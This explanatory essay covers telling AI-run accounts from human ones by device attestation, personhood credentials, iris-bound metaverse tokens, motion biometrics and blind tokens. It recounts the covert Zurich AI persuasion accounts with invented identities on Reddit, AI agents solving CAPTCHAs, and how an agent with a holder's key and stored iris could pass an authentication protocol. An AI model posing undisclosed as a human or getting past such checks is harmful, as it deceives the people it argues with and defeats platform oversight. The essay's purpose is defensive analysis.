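# Telling AI-run accounts from human ones on social platforms with device attestation and one-person-one-identity schemes, without revealing legal names

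## What would a platform need to know about an account?

An account on a social platform consists of a name, a login and a history of posts. A person or a program may run it, or the two may alternate. Programs that post by themselves, usually called bots, are nearly as old as the platforms, and users like some of them, such as those that remind people of a forum's rules. But programs have become better at passing for people. An AI agent, a large language model that acts through a browser or an app with little supervision, can argue a case, keep up an invented life story and reply at a pace plausible for a person.

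Engineers have proposed two kinds of remedy. Device attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that a phone or computer is genuine. One-person-one-identity schemes allow each person a single identity, in some versions without passing on the holder's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes one such version. Either remedy can put a "verified" badge on an account, but that word can refer to at least five different facts.

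### Five facts behind one badge

Suppose an account called harbour_light posts about local politics on a discussion forum. Its holder is the person who obtained its credential. Its operator is the person or program that decides what it posts at a given moment. Any one of the following five statements can be true of harbour_light while the other four are false.

1. The device is genuine. The account runs on an unmodified phone, which sits in a rack beside two hundred others. Software taps the screens, and the profile describes a woman who does not exist.
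2. The holder is a real person. Marta opened the account and passed a face check. She has nine more accounts on the forum, an AI agent writes for all ten from an emulated phone (software that imitates one), and the forum does not know what she is called.
3. The holder has no other account here. A campaign office set up harbour_light for its AI agent and never opened a second account. No person holds it, the agent runs on a server, and the office left no name.
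4. A person is operating the account now. An employee of a marketing firm types every word, on an emulated phone, behind one of forty invented profiles that the firm owns.
5. The platform knows the holder's legal name. It has a passport scan on file for a man who has since died. An agent on a server goes on posting through this account and through another that he had opened.

In practice, a single check can establish several of these facts. A passport check normally establishes the second and the fifth, and also the third if the platform keeps a list of the passports it has seen. It does not establish the fourth. Telling AI-run accounts from human ones without legal names means establishing the fourth fact without the fifth, but most techniques in this field aim at the first three. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a design for websites that admit only visitors for whom a person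 vouches. It acknowledges that a valid token shows that someone with an identity document stands behind the browser, but not that this person is the one reading. Tokens from a device maker establish only that the device is genuine.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the team did not contact the moderators beforehand. The moderators would have refused permission, according to *META*, their announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

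*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes the procedure. For some posts, a language model first read the poster's last hundred posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model chose one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that the posters had not deleted. Replies that used the guessed profile earned a delta 18% of the time, replies without it 17%, and replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9%, compared with a human baseline of 3%.

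These persuasion rates deserve some caution because more than half of the posts dropped out, the researchers never published the study, and, as Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, the team may partly have been persuading other language models. More relevant here, the draft reports that no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and the accounts collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Some users may still have had suspicions, since the forum's Rule 3 ordinarily seems to have barred them from saying so in the comments. The moderators' announcement had to explain that the rule did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts under that post.

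Reddit did better than its users at detecting the accounts, though it is hard to say how much better. Of the 34 accounts the team disclosed, Reddit had already removed 21 when the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025, and 13 were still active. Yet Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known of the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, so it had presumably caught the 21 without seeing that they were connected. Alpert and Adams call the order of events unclear and ask why the other 13 had not been removed. Reddit then banned those too, and the university formally warned the principal investigator, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

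The first two of the five facts would have stopped nobody, because the researchers were real people and could have bought genuine phones. A limit of one account per person would have cut the 34 accounts to one for each colleague willing to lend their identity to the project, but it would not have prevented the invented biographies. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a survivor of abuse or a trauma counsellor. A credential that shows its holder is a real person does not verify such claims.

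The fourth fact is ambiguous here as well. Models wrote all the comments, but a researcher read each one before it was posted and could veto it. All 34 accounts would therefore have passed a test for whether a living human was present at the moment of posting.

### Four kinds of account

The Zurich accounts were a fleet, meaning that one party ran many undeclared AI accounts as if they were independent people. Adler and colleagues call such invented people sockpuppets. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) documents a much busier fleet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four accounts, 0.02% of the users, produced 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32.4%, and several lines of evidence pointed to a single human controller. One line of evidence pointed the other way, because each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's. This was probably because the controller used many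 different prompts. A filter that looks for repetitive text would have missed these accounts. The third fact is the most useful against fleets, since a fleet needs many accounts.

Someone who hands their only account to an AI agent without saying so is a harder case. The phone is genuine, the holder is a real person with no second account, and the platform may even have a passport on file. The platform is wrong only about the fourth fact, who or what operates the account. One such account does less damage than a fleet, but the people who argue with it still think they are arguing with a person, and a limit on the number of accounts doesn't prevent that.

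On many accounts, a person will write most of the posts and let an assistant draft, translate or send the rest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and sells protection against bots, already sees this kind of mixing in its data. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back within one visit, as when a shopper browses in person and leaves the checkout to an assistant. The question of whether such an account is human has no single answer. At best, a platform can answer it for each post, and it has to decide whether a translated or polished post counts as human.

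The remaining kind is the declared bot, which some communities welcome. It can behave exactly like an undeclared bot. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used the same automated procedure to give awards to Reddit users from two sets of accounts. Profiles in one set opened with "I'm a bot, beep boop", while those in the other falsely presented the accounts as human. Only the profiles distinguished the two sets, so a label written by the operator is reliable only if the operator is honest.

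### Why the older signals no longer suffice

Porcelli recounts that for most of the web's history, sites counted each network address as one user and set visitors a puzzle where that fell short. Both methods relied on the assumption that a visitor is probably a person. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% a year earlier. Thales (2026), Imperva's parent company, divides that into 40% from bad bots and 13% from harmless automation. Cloudflare's count had reached about 57% by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this count covers requests for web pages and leaves out video, apps and email. Imperva, Thales and Cloudflare all sell defences against bots. Their figures undercut the old assumption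 about visitors, but they don't show what share of a social platform's accounts AI runs, because one crawler can fetch millions of pages without signing up.

CAPTCHAs ask a visitor to do something that is easy for people and supposedly hard for programs, such as picking out the tiles that show a bus. Early on, people could be paid to solve them in bulk, and Porcelli cites a 2010 price of one dollar per thousand solutions. Programs can now solve them without human help. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, including two image CAPTCHAs, to 97 people and to agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the CAPTCHAs, the scores of people and agents were statistically indistinguishable. Harder designs were somewhat more effective. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten kinds of interactive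 CAPTCHA, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70.4% on pages with distracting clutter, including every text puzzle but only 26% of the tasks that involve rearranging a board. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so success rates have probably risen.

How a visitor solves a puzzle still gives some evidence of whether it is a person or an agent. When the two scored alike, Rmus and colleagues could separate them by traces such as the order of clicks. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation; scores alone gave 0.55. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, so they probably have a commercial interest in the method, but they also report that on three of the tasks Centaur, a model trained on 10.7 million human decisions, passed as human in 44% of its runs. Cloudflare's Precursor takes a similar approach, tracking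 pointer movements and typing rhythm through a whole visit. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that bots now run in real browsers and pass individual CAPTCHAs without raising suspicion. Pointer movements can't reveal that a person is pasting in an agent's text, though, because a person is still moving the mouse.

Reading the posts helps even less. Porcelli cites a study in which 4,600 participants failed to recognise self-descriptions written by a language model, and a newer one in which judges compared a person with GPT-4.5, now an old model, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Adler and colleagues list AI-content detectors among the defences that capable AI often defeats. Better detectors still wouldn't show whether a person runs the account, because a person can ask an AI for a draft, read it and choose to post it.

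### Terms from cryptography and privacy

The most basic idea behind schemes that try to do better than puzzles is the public-key signature. The signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one private and publishes the other. Software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that message with the matching private key. The check fails if even one letter of the message changes. With a sound scheme, nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed the message, which may be a person who tapped a button or a program.

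A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from its code or find two inputs with the same code. A service can therefore compare codes without storing the original data. Hashing protects only data that are hard to guess. For example, a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and find the one that matches a stored code.

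A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a friend who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. He shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. With more advanced mathematics, a user can prove to a platform that she has one of the million credentials an issuer has signed, without revealing which one.

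In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent users, as the controller of the four Moltbook accounts did. Porcelli recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's result that such attacks are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities. Most schemes that promise one account per person therefore require users to trust an issuer, a body that checks applicants and hands out credentials.

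An anonymous post has no identifier linking it to the author's other posts. A pseudonymous user keeps one name that does not reveal their legal identity, and can build or lose a reputation under it, as with karma on Reddit. A platform can ban a pseudonymous account without knowing who owns it, but the ban has little effect if the same person can immediately open another.

Two uses of a credential are unlinkable if nobody can tell that they come from the same holder. Adler and colleagues require this between platforms, even if the platforms and the issuer pool their records. Porcelli gives the example of a reader called Alice who visits three sites. Each site counts one visitor, and nobody can discover that all three are Alice, so nobody can add up the counts to find how many people visited. The guarantee covers only the credential, so Alice's network address or her writing can still give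 her away. The Zurich team's software could start guessing at a user's age, ethnicity and politics from only their last hundred posts and comments.

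## How do metaverse schemes bind an avatar to one person?

Identity binding means tying an account to one person by a document, a biometric or a key. Several detailed proposals for it come from research on the metaverse, a loose name for shared 3D worlds that people usually enter through a headset and explore as avatars. The researchers were mostly concerned with human harassers and impostors, not AI agents, but an avatar poses the same problem as a social media account because other users can't see who controls it.

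### Why designers wanted one verified identity

During the public beta of Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, a tester reported that other players had sexually harassed her avatar. Soon afterwards, a researcher from the campaign group SumOfUs reported a worse incident. In *A Secure Authentication Framework to Guarantee the Traceability of Avatars in Metaverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude from these two cases that somebody must be able to trace an avatar to the person behind it. The avatar's looks aren't enough to identify that person, because two players can create identical avatars. The device isn't enough either, because a malicious player may get hold of a headset on which someone else has logged in.

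Ghirmai, Mebrahtom and colleagues (2023) also worry about copied avatars in *Self-Sovereign Identity for Trust and Interoperability in the Metaverse*, noting that an avatar can mimic another's behaviour as well as its features. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Trustless Architecture of Blockchain-enabled Metaverse*, are more concerned with how many accounts one attacker can control, and give the example of a Sybil attacker who uses many zombie accounts to control an election.

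The remaining motive is convenience, since each virtual world has its own accounts and users cannot carry their avatars or purchases from one to the next. Sorrentino (2024), in *A unique digital identity in the metaverse*, argues that a single digital identity would solve this and make people safer too. Users with dozens of logins reuse passwords or pick weak ones, which helps identity thieves, and users increasingly want to know that the people they meet are authentic. (A University of Alicante chair that Meta finances published the paper, with a statement that the work is independent.) His closest model is the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that every EU member state must offer and that links a national identity to documents such as driving licences and diplomas.

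A person with a single identity in this sense can still have several public personas. Sorrentino expects a unique core with many avatars linked to it, and he repeats the World Economic Forum's example of a lawyer who plays in a punk band and wants to keep the stage persona out of the office. He also counts chatbots and virtual agents, as well as avatars, as part of identity in the metaverse, so his scheme might allow agent accounts while showing whose agents they are. The lawyer's anonymity depends on who can see the links to the core.

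Sorrentino himself is uneasy about that. A private wallet provider would gain enormous power, and a state provider could control its citizens' identities, which is dangerous where the rule of law is weak. About 117 countries have no government-recognised system for proving identity online, so a worldwide platform that required one would exclude a large share of its potential users. Users also can't replace stolen iris data as they would a stolen password.

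### Identifiers without a central provider

Some designers hoped to avoid the all-powerful provider through self-sovereign identity, in which users hold their own credentials and show them directly to each service. Ghirmai and colleagues would give each user a non-transferable NFT, a unique token recorded on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly alter it. A virtual art gallery open to everyone would recognise returning visitors by their tokens. But each token is unique to a wallet, the software that holds a user's keys, and a person or an AI agent can open many wallets. For an adults-only gallery, Ghirmai and colleagues bring back an issuer in the form of a mediator, trusted by both sides, who confirms that the visitor is over 18.

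Xu and colleagues want every virtual human to obtain a decentralised identifier before it enters the world. Sensors would collect the applicant's personal data, including fingerprints or a face, and a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would check them. They call a secure mapping from avatar to real person a challenging problem, and their sketch leaves much of it unsolved. A smart contract can check that data have the right format and satisfy a rule, but not whether they came from a living face or a stored file. Xu and colleagues also do not explain how the contract would compare a newcomer with everyone already registered.

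### The identity token of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues keep the issuer, which they call the identity provider, and use the blockchain only to publish its decisions. Their framework combines a private key with a biometric. They chose the iris because a headset already covers the eyes.

A player registers by giving the provider their legal identity, an anonymous name M, an iris template T and a public key y. After reviewing these, the provider signs a "metaverse identity token" containing T, y, M and two other values, h and R, and publishes it on the blockchain. The provider stores the legal identity alongside the token in a private database.

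The values h and R let the player sign any number of avatars with one key. The mathematics takes place in a group, here a set of q elements that are all powers of one element g. Computing g^a from a is easy, but in a large group nobody can feasibly recover a from g^a. The player picks a secret number x as the private key and publishes

y = g^(1/x),

where 1/x is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by x, counting modulo q. A hash function turns the anonymous name M into a group element m. The player then picks a random number r and computes

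h = m·y^r and R = g^r.

An ordinary hash fits only one message in practice. This one is a chameleon hash, which means that the owner of x can make the same h fit other messages later. For a new message M', such as the description of an avatar, with hash m', the owner computes

R' = (h/m')^x.

The value R' serves as a signature on M', because computing it without x is infeasible under a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

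A verifier checks M with a pairing, a function e that multiplies exponents without revealing them, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The verifier accepts M if e(h/m, g) = e(R, y). For the original name, h/m equals y^r, which is g^(r/x), so the left side is e(g, g)^(r/x). The right side is e(g^r, g^(1/x)), which has the same value. For the new message, the right side is e((h/m')^x, g^(1/x)). The exponents x and 1/x cancel, leaving e(h/m', g), which is the left side.

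A toy group with q = 11 shows the cancellation. Let x = 3. Then 1/x = 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1 when divided by 11, and y = g^4. With m = g^2 and r = 2, the player gets h = g^2·g^8 = g^10 and R = g^2. The check compares 8 × 1 with 2 × 4, and both are 8. Now the player signs an avatar whose description hashes to m' = g^7. Then h/m' = g^3, so R' = g^9, and the check compares 3 × 1 with 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves 3 when divided by 11. Anyone could find x by trial in a group this small, so a real group must have far too many elements to search.

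### Challenge, response and tracing

Suppose avatar A approaches avatar B, and B wants to know that the right person is controlling A. The protocol has four steps.

1. A sends its identity token and its "virtual identity", which consists of the avatar's description and the matching R'.
2. B checks the provider's signature on the token and runs the pairing check on the avatar. If both succeed, B sends a random number as a challenge.
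3. A's headset captures the player's iris and converts the image into a numerical feature. It hides the challenge in that feature as a watermark, signs the result with x and sends it back as A's "physical identity".
4. B extracts the watermark and compares it with the challenge, compares the iris with the template in the token, and runs the pairing check again.

The watermark is meant to stop replay attacks, in which an attacker sends an iris feature captured earlier. B can repeat the challenge at any time, and the headset responds without any action from the player. In a two-way version, B also answers a challenge, and the two avatars get a shared key for an encrypted conversation.

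If A harasses B, B can send the token, the avatar's identity and the iris response to the provider, which repeats the checks and looks up A's legal name. These checks all concern identity, and Yang and colleagues do not specify what evidence of harassment B must supply. So, as they describe the procedure, anyone whose challenge an avatar has answered could ask for its holder's name.

Both sides of the two-way protocol together took under a second on either a desktop PC or a 2017-class smartphone, and about two seconds on a Raspberry Pi-type board. Tracing took roughly 75 milliseconds to match the iris, 35 to extract the watermark and 65 to verify the signature. Yang and colleagues also embedded 128-bit challenges in iris data from two public datasets to test whether the watermark harms iris recognition. They report that the rates of false rejection and false acceptance stayed "almost the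 same". These simulations used existing images, so they didn't test how well a headset would capture an iris while its wearer moves about.

### Would it keep out an AI agent?

Yang and colleagues define the player as the person who manipulates the avatar, so in their model the holder and the operator are always the same person. The attackers they consider all act against the holder's wishes, by copying an avatar's looks, taking over a device or replaying old data.

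A holder who wants an AI agent to run her avatar can give it her private key x and a stored image of her iris. When a challenge arrives, the agent embeds it in the old iris feature, signs the result and sends it. B accepts because the challenge is fresh, the iris matches and the signature is valid. Yang and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss a false accuser who wants to frame an honest avatar, saying that embedding a fresh challenge in outdated biometrics "is easy to accomplish". The accuser fails only because he lacks the private key, which the agent has. Their simulation did much the same thing as the agent, since it put new challenges into old images with no living eye present.

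The agent may not even need the stored image. In the simulation, the template was the same kind of iris feature that players send as a response, and the template is public. Yang and colleagues describe no test for rejecting responses that resemble the template too closely. If an implementation worked this way, anyone with the private key could build a valid response from data on the blockchain, and the second factor would add little protection even against an ordinary thief.

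This would be harder with a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is present, or with a key that the holder cannot copy out of the headset. The framework includes neither. Even with both, a willing holder could wear the headset while an AI agent chose the avatar's words.

Yang and colleagues' framework might still be useful against fleets of accounts if each person could register only once, but it doesn't require that. The provider reviews an applicant's legal identity but doesn't compare the name or the iris with earlier registrations. It could add this comparison, since it stores all the names, and World, a project that enrols people by scanning their irises, relies on a similar one. The comparison would also have to cover every other provider whose tokens the platform accepts. The framework also lets a player sign any number of avatars with one token. A platform that wanted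 a limit would have to count the avatars for each token itself, which would be easy because every avatar shows its token.

### What the token reveals

That visible token is bad for privacy because it links a player's avatars. A player who appears as a teacher in one world and a political activist in another presents the same token in both, so anyone who meets the two avatars can tell that they belong to one person. In Sorrentino's example, the law firm's clients could recognise the punk. Yang and colleagues argue that their protocol protects users because authentication never reveals a player's real identity. B doesn't learn A's name, but the scheme gives A only a pseudonym, not unlinkability.

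The iris template is a more serious problem, because someone with another iris image of the same person, such as one from an employer's entry system, could search the public templates and attach a name to every matching avatar. Publishing only an ordinary hash of the template would not work, because two images of one eye always differ slightly and their hashes would differ completely. Each avatar that issues a challenge also receives a new iris feature to keep. Sorrentino's warning about stolen biometrics applies especially to a ledger designed so that nobody can erase it.

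The platform doesn't need to hold legal names under this design, but the provider can link every token to a name on its own. Users are therefore anonymous only as long as the provider is honest, keeps its database secure and resists demands for access.

### Body motion as an identifier

Headset users reveal a biometric through their movements, even without an iris scan. To animate an avatar, a headset sends the position and angle of the head and hands to a server, usually 60 to 144 times a second, and the server passes them on to other users. *Towards Zero-trust Security for the Metaverse* (2023) proposes using biometrics for continuous authentication. A single check at login is vulnerable to an attacker replaying the real user's recorded data, whereas a continuous check could detect that someone else has taken over.

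In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied how distinctive players' movements are in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks with two swords. They obtained about 2.7 million game recordings that players competing on a public leaderboard had uploaded from 55,541 accounts. For each sliced block they computed 232 numbers, of which 22 described the block and the cut, and the rest summarised the movement of the head and hands in the second before and the second after. Because one model for all the players would have needed too much memory, they trained groups of smaller models on about 5,000 players each and combined the outputs.

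After training on five minutes of play per person, the system used 100 seconds of motion to pick the right player out of 55,541 in 94.33% of cases. Accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds and 48.45% with two. The test recordings came from separate sessions, nearly always on different days. Movement supplied 73.9% of the information that the models used, while fixed measurements such as height and arm length supplied 22.9%. The system identified people with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, probably because practice makes a player's style more consistent.

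This result is impressive, but the system always chooses one of the players it already knows. A platform that wanted one account per person would also have to recognise when a newcomer matches nobody. Errors would matter more on such a platform too. At 94.33% accuracy, the system misidentifies about 3,150 of the 55,541 players, and the task gets harder as the number of players grows. Nair and colleagues also point out that some people in their data may have had several accounts, which the study counted as different people, and that their results may not carry over to other applications. People are easy to compare when they all slice blocks on cue, but may be harder to compare when they are standing around and chatting.

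Even imperfect identification is a privacy concern. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) conclude that a user who changes avatar and username may still be identifiable, and that an observer may be able to link several seemingly anonymous accounts. The observer doesn't need to break into anything, because an app receives motion data as part of its normal operation, and another user can film the avatar and estimate the movements from the video. The same linking that threatens pseudonyms could also help a platform counter Sybil attacks by detecting one person behind several avatars.

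### Masked and synthetic motion

One response is to disguise the user's motion before it leaves their control. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network to recognise what a player is doing and another to recognise who is doing it. They then trained a third to alter the motion so that the first network's output stays the same but the second's changes. The alteration depends on 32 random numbers that the software draws at the start of each session, so the user moves like the same stranger throughout a session and a different one in the next.

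Among 1,000 players, three models identified the right person 90.3% to 96.5% of the time from raw motion, but at most 3.7% of the time from masked motion, even when the attacker had trained on masked recordings. An earlier method adds noise to measurements such as height and wingspan, but an attacker who knew about it could still identify players up to 96.3% of the time. Testing against informed attackers matters because attackers adapt, but 26 of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed tested only against attackers who were unaware of the masking.

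The masking adds less than a millisecond of computing delay and changed game scores by only 0.7% on average, but it shifted the point where a sword met a block by about 6.5 centimetres, which is too much for remote surgery. It doesn't protect users from the headset's maker, which receives the raw motion data first. In a study with 182 participants, viewers flagged masked recordings only slightly more often than untouched ones, but a classifier detected masked motion almost every time. A platform could therefore refuse users who mask. It would have a reason to if it counted people by their motion, because masking makes a regular visitor look like a new person at every visit.

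An AI agent would have to generate its own motion, and there is little evidence on whether it could pass as a person. The same study included recordings from a program trained to play Beat Saber, and viewers could easily tell these from human play. That was in 2023, and generated motion has probably improved since. Wang and McMahan (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, created 100 synthetic movers from recordings of 100 people assembling virtual construction toys. They paired the recordings, aligned each pair step by step and averaged the movements. In a mixed set of 200 real and synthetic movers, an identification model correctly identified the mover 91% of the time on one task and 89% on the other, compared with 93% and 94% for the 100 real people alone. It seldom confused a synthetic mover with either of its sources.

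Such a model treats an averaged recording as a separate person with consistent habits. A Sybil attacker could therefore create fake identities from public motion data without hiring anyone. But Wang and McMahan did not test whether a detector could tell the synthetic recordings from real ones, and their participants only repeated an assembly task. An avatar in conversation has to turn towards whoever speaks and catch what someone throws, and averaging old recordings cannot produce these responses.

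A holder who cooperates could avoid most of these difficulties by letting an agent reuse recordings of her gestures. The server receives only a stream of coordinates. Unless the headset signs them with a key that its owner can't copy, the server can't reliably distinguish sensor data from a recording or a model's output.

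## What does device attestation prove?

Phones already contain private keys that their owners can't copy, and device attestation uses such a key to sign its statements. A protected processor inside the phone creates the keys, stores them and signs with them, without releasing them to apps or the user. Apple calls its version the Secure Enclave and describes its protection against key extraction as very strong, even when an attacker has compromised the phone's main processor.

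### App Attest on an iPhone

Apple designed its attestation service, App Attest, to defend against modified apps. According to Apple's *DeviceCheck*, a modified copy might contain game cheats or give free access to paid content, so the app's server needs a way to recognise genuine copies. If the forum that hosts harbour_light has an iPhone app, the procedure in Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* runs roughly as follows.

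1. The app asks for a new key pair. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, and the app gets an identifier, which is a hash of the public key.
2. The forum's server sends the app a random number as a one-time challenge.
3. The app asks Apple to attest the key. Apple returns a certificate, which is a signed statement containing the public key and a code. The code is a hash of the challenge together with data about the app.
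4. The app forwards the certificate and the data to the forum's server. The server checks that the signatures lead back to Apple's root certificate, recomputes the code from the challenge it sent, and confirms that the data contain the identifier of the forum's own app.
5. The server stores the public key with the user's account, after making sure that no other account already uses it.

The forum can then require a signature on each comment. The app combines the comment with a new challenge, the Secure Enclave signs a hash of the result, and a counter goes up. The challenge and counter guard against replay attacks.

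A valid signature is good evidence that a genuine copy of the app, on a genuine Apple device, sent the comment. The forum also learns the app's version and whether it came from the App Store, but it doesn't receive a name, phone number or serial number. Apple's separate attestation service for workplaces can include the serial number, since an employer may want to check that it owns a laptop. The key stays the same from one comment to the next, so it serves as a pseudonym for one installation of the app. The forum gains little from this, because it can already link comments by account name and can't use the key to link them to activity in another company's app, which would have a different key.

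Apple acknowledges that App Attest can't definitively identify a device whose operating system has been compromised, and an attacker could use one such device to attest many modified copies of an app. A server can therefore ask Apple roughly how many keys the app has attested on a given device over a 30-day period, a figure given in Apple's developer talk *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026). According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, an unexpectedly high count can indicate fraud but can't prove it.

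### Play Integrity on Android

With Google's counterpart, Play Integrity, Google examines the evidence itself and reports a verdict, whereas Apple gives the server a certificate and instructions for checking it. On newer phones, the evidence depends on a key Google has placed in the hardware, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

Google's *Integrity verdicts* lists what the verdict sent to the server contains. It includes a hash of the request, so nobody can attach an old verdict to a new comment. It also shows whether Google Play recognises the app and whether the user got the app from there. Most importantly, it includes a label for the device. On Android 13 or later, the standard label means that the phone is a certified Android device running the manufacturer's certified operating system, and that its bootloader, the program that starts the operating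 system, is locked. A stricter label also requires a security update from the past year. Phones with signs of tampering and emulators that fail Google's checks get no label.

Marta's AI agent, which wrote for ten accounts from an emulated phone, would probably fail device attestation, but the two hundred real phones in a rack would pass. An optional entry in the verdict shows how often the platform's app has requested a verdict on the same device in the past hour, and the top band starts above 50 requests. That may expose a phone that is more active than a person could be, but it wouldn't distinguish a program that posts a few times an hour from a person who posts often.

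### Marking a device without learning who owns it

A platform that wants to limit accounts per device has to remember which devices it has seen. Apple's DeviceCheck lets each developer store two binary digits per device on Apple's servers. A forum might set the first digit to 1 when someone opens an account on the device and the second when it bans an account for spam.

Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data* describes the exchange. The app obtains a temporary token from the device, and the forum's server sends the token to Apple with the forum's authentication key. Apple replies with the two digits and the month in which they last changed. The forum never sees a serial number, and Apple doesn't know what the digits mean. The digits remain stored if the user deletes the app. Gizmodo gives the example of someone who reinstalls an app to get a second free trial and finds it has already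 expired. Google is testing a similar feature with three digits.

This method can recognise a device without revealing its owner's name, but counting devices is a poor way to count people. If a platform allows one account per device, someone with two phones and a tablet can open three accounts, while a family of four sharing one tablet can open only one. Apple makes the developer responsible for resetting the digits when a user sells a device, but the developer may never learn of the sale, so the buyer can be blocked because of the previous owner's ban.

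A limit of one account per device raises an attacker's cost for each additional account from almost nothing to the price of a phone. If a used phone costs $60 and lasts a year, each account costs $5 a month. This would stop many people who want to get around a ban, but not a business that earns more than $5 a month from each account.

### Tokens that the issuer can't recognise

App Attest and Play Integrity work inside apps. On the web, a lasting device key would be more dangerous, because sites that received the same key could combine their records of a visitor. Privacy Pass avoids this by using blind tokens. According to Mozilla, it was developed in 2018 to reduce the number of CAPTCHAs that Cloudflare showed users of Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses.

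The protocol has four roles. The client is the user's browser or device. The attester checks something about the client, such as whether the device is genuine, and limits how many tokens the client can get. The issuer signs the tokens, and the origin is the website that accepts them. One organisation can take several roles.

The issuer signs each token without seeing it, which takes surprisingly little mathematics. Take an issuer that publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. All calculations are modulo 33, so only remainders count. The secret number undoes the public one: if you raise a number to the power of 3 and the result to the power of 7, you get the original number back. The exchange then works like this:

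1. Marta's phone picks a random serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its secret power. 7^7 is 823,543, which leaves 28, and the issuer returns the 28.
3. The phone removes the blinding by dividing 28 by 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5, although the issuer has seen neither number.
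4. Later, the phone gives a website the token (5, 14). The website computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the serial number, so the website accepts the token and notes the 5 to prevent anyone from spending it again.

The division works because the issuer has in effect computed 5^7 × 2^21. Raising 2 to the power of 21 is the same as raising it to the power of 3 and then 7, which gives 2 again. Dividing by 2 therefore leaves 5^7, the same result as if the issuer had signed the 5 openly.

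Suppose the issuer and the website compare records to find out which token was Marta's. The issuer's records show that Marta's phone sent 7 and received 28. The website has two valid tokens, (5, 14) and (4, 16). The first fits Marta's request with the blinding number 2, but the second also fits, with the blinding number 10, because 4 × 10^3 = 4,000 also leaves a remainder of 7. Only Marta's phone holds the blinding number it used. In a real system, every token the issuer has signed fits every request in its records equally well, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

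Unlimited computing power would help a forger, though, because it would let them factor the issuer's number. It is easy to factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, so real issuers use a number hundreds of digits long that nobody can feasibly factor. In Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the serial number is a random 32-byte string, and each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic.

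### Apple's tokens and the promise not to collude

Apple combined the two techniques in 2022 with Private Access Tokens. The client is an iPhone, an iPad or a Mac, and Apple is the attester. A separate company issues the tokens, and websites can accept them in place of a CAPTCHA. Mozilla opposes the design but credits it with giving each user a limited batch of single-use tokens that websites can't use to link visits.

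This privacy depends on Apple and the issuer not colluding, which users have to take on trust. Apple knows which device is asking for a token, and the issuer knows which website wants one. Apple relays the request so that the issuer doesn't see the device's network address, but if the two companies pooled their records, they could work out which device visited which site. The blind signature hides the link between request and token from everyone without requiring this trust, but it doesn't hide the additional information that Apple's design gives the two companies.

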